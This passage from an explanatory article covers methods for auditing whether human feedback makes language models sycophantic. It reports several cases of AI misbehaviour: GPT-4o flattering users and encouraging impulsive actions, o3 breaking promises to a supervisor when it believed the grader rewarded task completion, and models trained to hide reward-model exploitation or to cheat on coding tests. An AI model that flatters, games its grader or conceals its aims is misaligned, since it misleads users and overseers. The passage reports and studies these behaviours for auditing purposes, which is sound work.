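| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 53% | 84% | 88% | 87% |

Across the three models and three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The models were, on average, already about as sycophantic after instruction tuning as at the end of training. OLMo 3's jump from 82% to 94% followed a stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which no rater judges the answers.

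These results make preference training look less important than many researchers had assumed, but they don't rule out human influence, because people also write or choose the examples for instruction tuning. Successive training stages also differ in data, method and length, so a change from one stage to the next has several possible causes. A control branch would rule out some of them.

### What the probes should measure

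"Sycophancy" covers behaviours that can arise at different points in training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 13 saved versions of models from five families in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to drop an answer when the user merely objected was largely absent from pretrained models but appeared in every later version. Testing for only one of these behaviours would therefore give a misleading picture of when sycophancy began.

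Counting changed answers can also mislead. Yao and colleagues distinguish how strongly a model favors an answer from how far a suggestion shifts that preference. Suppose the correct answer leads a wrong one by 1.0 in log-odds, and a user's suggestion shifts the balance by 1.5 toward the wrong one, so the model switches. After more training, the correct answer leads by 2.0 and the suggestion still shifts the balance by 1.5, so the model no longer switches. The probe set would show less sycophancy even though the suggestion has as much influence as before. Where possible, the operator should record answer probabilities as well as the answers.

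Each probe also needs a neutral version, because a model may change its answer after any extra message. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 saved versions of models, compares a user's opinion or challenge with a neutral filler line. Yao and colleagues similarly include a sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it.

People who steer the model shouldn't see the probes or the scores while making decisions. Otherwise they may fit the model to the probe set, just as users of interactive tools can fit a model to its validation data.

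### A worked audit

Suppose an operator has 500 probes in which the user states a false belief, and measures how often the assistant agrees. The saved copy agrees 20% of the time. After a round of training, the main branch agrees 31% of the time and the control branch 22%. The estimated effect of the feedback is

(31 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 9 percentage points.

Both branches started from the same copy, so its score cancels out and only the two final scores matter. If the two sets of answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

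√(0.31 × 0.69 / 500 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 500) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 5.4 points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 to 14.4 points.

The operator can reduce the margin of error by comparing the branches question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose 75 probes get an agreeing answer only from the main branch and 30 only from the control. The difference is still 45 out of 500, or 9 points, but the margin shrinks to 3.9 points because questions where the branches match no longer add noise.

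Rewording the same questions, by contrast, widens the margin of error. If the 500 probes are 100 questions in five wordings each, and answers to different wordings correlate at 0.5, the variance triples and the original margin grows from 5.4 to 9.4 points. The 9-point effect could then be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, cites evidence that accounting for groups of related questions can more than triple the standard error.

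### Why one run of each branch isn't enough

None of these margins accounts for the variation between otherwise identical training runs. When Itzhak and colleagues changed only the random seed, some cognitive biases were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five versions of each model that differed only in the seed. Fine-tuning made all of them more harmful, but by varying amounts.

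Suppose the rate of agreement varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run of each branch, the standard error is √(2.8² + 3² + 3²), or about 5.1 points, and the margin is 9.9 points, so the 9-point effect is no longer clearly different from zero. Even with unlimited probes, the margin would stay above 8 points. Five runs of each branch would reduce the margin to 6.6 points or less.

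The same applies to the second operator. If that person's branch agrees 24% of the time, the gap between the two operators is 7 points, with a margin of error of 5.5 points, not counting variation between runs. Two people are also too few to estimate how much operators differ in general.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when feedback has no effect. Over ten independent rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Rounds of a real training run share much of their history, so the chance would usually be lower, but still above 5%. An operator who tracks eight leanings over ten rounds should expect about four false alarms even if none of the leanings is changing.

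One remedy is to set a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5% among ten rounds raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.81 and the margin in the example from 5.4 to 7.8 points. Another is to repeat the comparison with new training runs and probes after an alarm. The second estimate will often be smaller, because people tend to follow up results that chance has exaggerated. Kaplan's preliminary test found an 18-point shift towards self-interested answers, which fell to 12 points with new questions.

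### Planting a known bias

If the audit detects no effect from the feedback, there may be none, or the audit may be too weak to detect it. To find out which effects the audit can detect, the operator can add a bias of known strength to a copy of the model and run the audit on that copy.

Kaplan trained models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers from zero to 100% while keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. One set of probes then measured how often each model declined chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required.

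As a check for false differences, every model answered each probe twice. The two sets of answers differed by 0.6 points on average, and the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan defines the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors, the size of true change that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting. In the worked example, this is 7.8 points, or about 14 points after allowing for variation between runs. Halving the part that comes from the choice of questions takes four times as many independent questions, and halving the part that comes from training takes four times as many runs. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change Kaplan could detect was about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more.

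An operator who finds no clear effect should also report how large an effect the test could have missed. If the main branch had ended at 23% and the control at 22%, the 90% interval for the difference would have run from −3.3 to 5.3 points. The operator could then report that any effect was probably smaller than 5.3 points in either direction, though this again ignores variation between runs.

Planting a bias can also show what the test misses. One of Kaplan's models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers, and operators can turn this off. The table shows how the model's rate of desired answers changed compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

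| Share of harmful answers in training | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 points | −5 points |
| 50% | −1 | −15 |
| 75% | −1 | −30 |
| 100% | −12 | −43 |

An operator who tested the model only with reasoning on would have found almost no change at a harmful share of 75%. But measurements of the model's internal activity shifted steadily as that share rose, so the training had changed the model even when its answers looked the same.

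To calibrate an audit of human feedback, the operator could reverse 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the comparisons in separate copies of the data, so that the answer agreeing with the user wins. Min and colleagues used a similar method to test influence scores. If the audit detects the bias in the 5% copy but misses it in the 2% copy, a real bias about as strong as the one in the 2% copy could also go unnoticed. Real biases may be harder to find than planted ones, for instance because they appear only with certain users.

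Hidden biases are a harder test of auditing methods. Anthropic had four teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a similar model so that others can test their own methods.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a company failing to catch a bias before release. OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and users soon complained that the model flattered them excessively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

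The update combined several changes, including changes to memory and to how the model used recent data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the model more sycophantic because they can favour agreeable answers.

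OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive results.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly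 flagged sycophancy.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' approval. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, they will probably also prefer the flattering version in a test. Prompts that stated false beliefs or proposed bad business ideas would have given evidence that didn't depend on whether users enjoyed the answer.

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates made the model too flattering. Comparing the March and April versions could reveal only what had changed, so OpenAI also needed an absolute standard to detect the sycophancy they shared.

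OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery that users tire of, but some users might enjoy flattery for months. The changes OpenAI announced later address the failure more directly. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, treat problems with model behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some users.

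OpenAI could have used control branches to measure how much the user ratings contributed. With three changes, for example, it could train one model with all three and three more that each leave one out. If removing the ratings lowered sycophancy by 10 points, that would be their effect when combined with the other two changes. Testing every combination would take eight models. OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison, so the ratings' share of the problem remains uncertain.

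### Comparing stages of one training run

A probe set works badly if a model behaves well only because it expects a reward for doing so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this by measuring how much a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores its output. They repeated the test at several stages of a single training run, which used reinforcement learning to improve the abilities of OpenAI's o3 model and included no safety training.

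They changed those beliefs by fine-tuning the model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. In a second copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate of that style when the users prefer it.

If the model simply followed the users, the gap would be negative. In other copies, the grader conflicts with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, or two authorities other than the grader conflict with each other. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), covers three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions, which required 36 fine-tuned copies for each of four stages.

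Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Those pairs served much like a control branch, because their gaps should also have grown if later versions had merely absorbed the documents better.

The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the task. The table gives the share of cases in which it broke the promise.

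| Stage | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An ordinary test of the late version could therefore find it honest or dishonest depending on what it believed the grader wanted.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models with known leanings. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tests had an average grader gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. But a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which is plausible, but the check was only partly successful.

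The evidence about o3 comes from one run, and the trend was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. The fine-tuning could also have had unintended effects. Because the documents described an automated grader, the study can't show that models trained on human ratings learn to please raters in the same way. Testing that would require documents about what raters reward and saved copies of a model from a run that used their feedback.

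### Cost, privacy and access

Auditing one round with three branches and five runs per branch takes 15 training runs, so auditing ten rounds would take 150. An operator can save money by auditing only rounds with major changes, or by using shorter runs and smaller models. Itzhak and colleagues cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Averaged over three seeds, their models' bias scores correlated at only 0.49 and 0.59 with those of the original, fully trained models. An operator who uses such shortcuts may therefore find the general pattern but misjudge individual biases.

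Logs also take staff time. Barker and colleagues interviewed three practitioners, and two worried about having to chase coworkers for entries. All three expected one person to be responsible for each log.

A log detailed enough to trace a leaning to one rater can also be used to monitor that rater. If it includes questionnaires about politics or racial attitudes, a leak or a manager looking through the records could do real harm. Replacing names with codes helps, but a rare combination of age, location and job can still identify someone. The operator can also store the key to the codes separately, restrict who may see individual records and report results only for groups above a minimum size. Barker and colleagues suggest letting most staff read a log and few edit it, but that arrangement suits records of operators' decisions better than records of raters' beliefs. Raters who fear that the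 log will affect their pay may also give the answers they think the operator wants, which would bias the feedback the audit is meant to measure.

Only someone with the saved copies, the feedback and the means to continue training can run the full audit. For most commercial models, that means the developer or a partner it gives access to, as OpenAI did with Apollo Research. Yang and colleagues could work independently because the developers of the three models they studied had released copies from each stage and most of the training data. Outsiders with access only to finished models can run the same probes on successive versions and detect a change, but they can't tell whether raters, operators or something else caused it.
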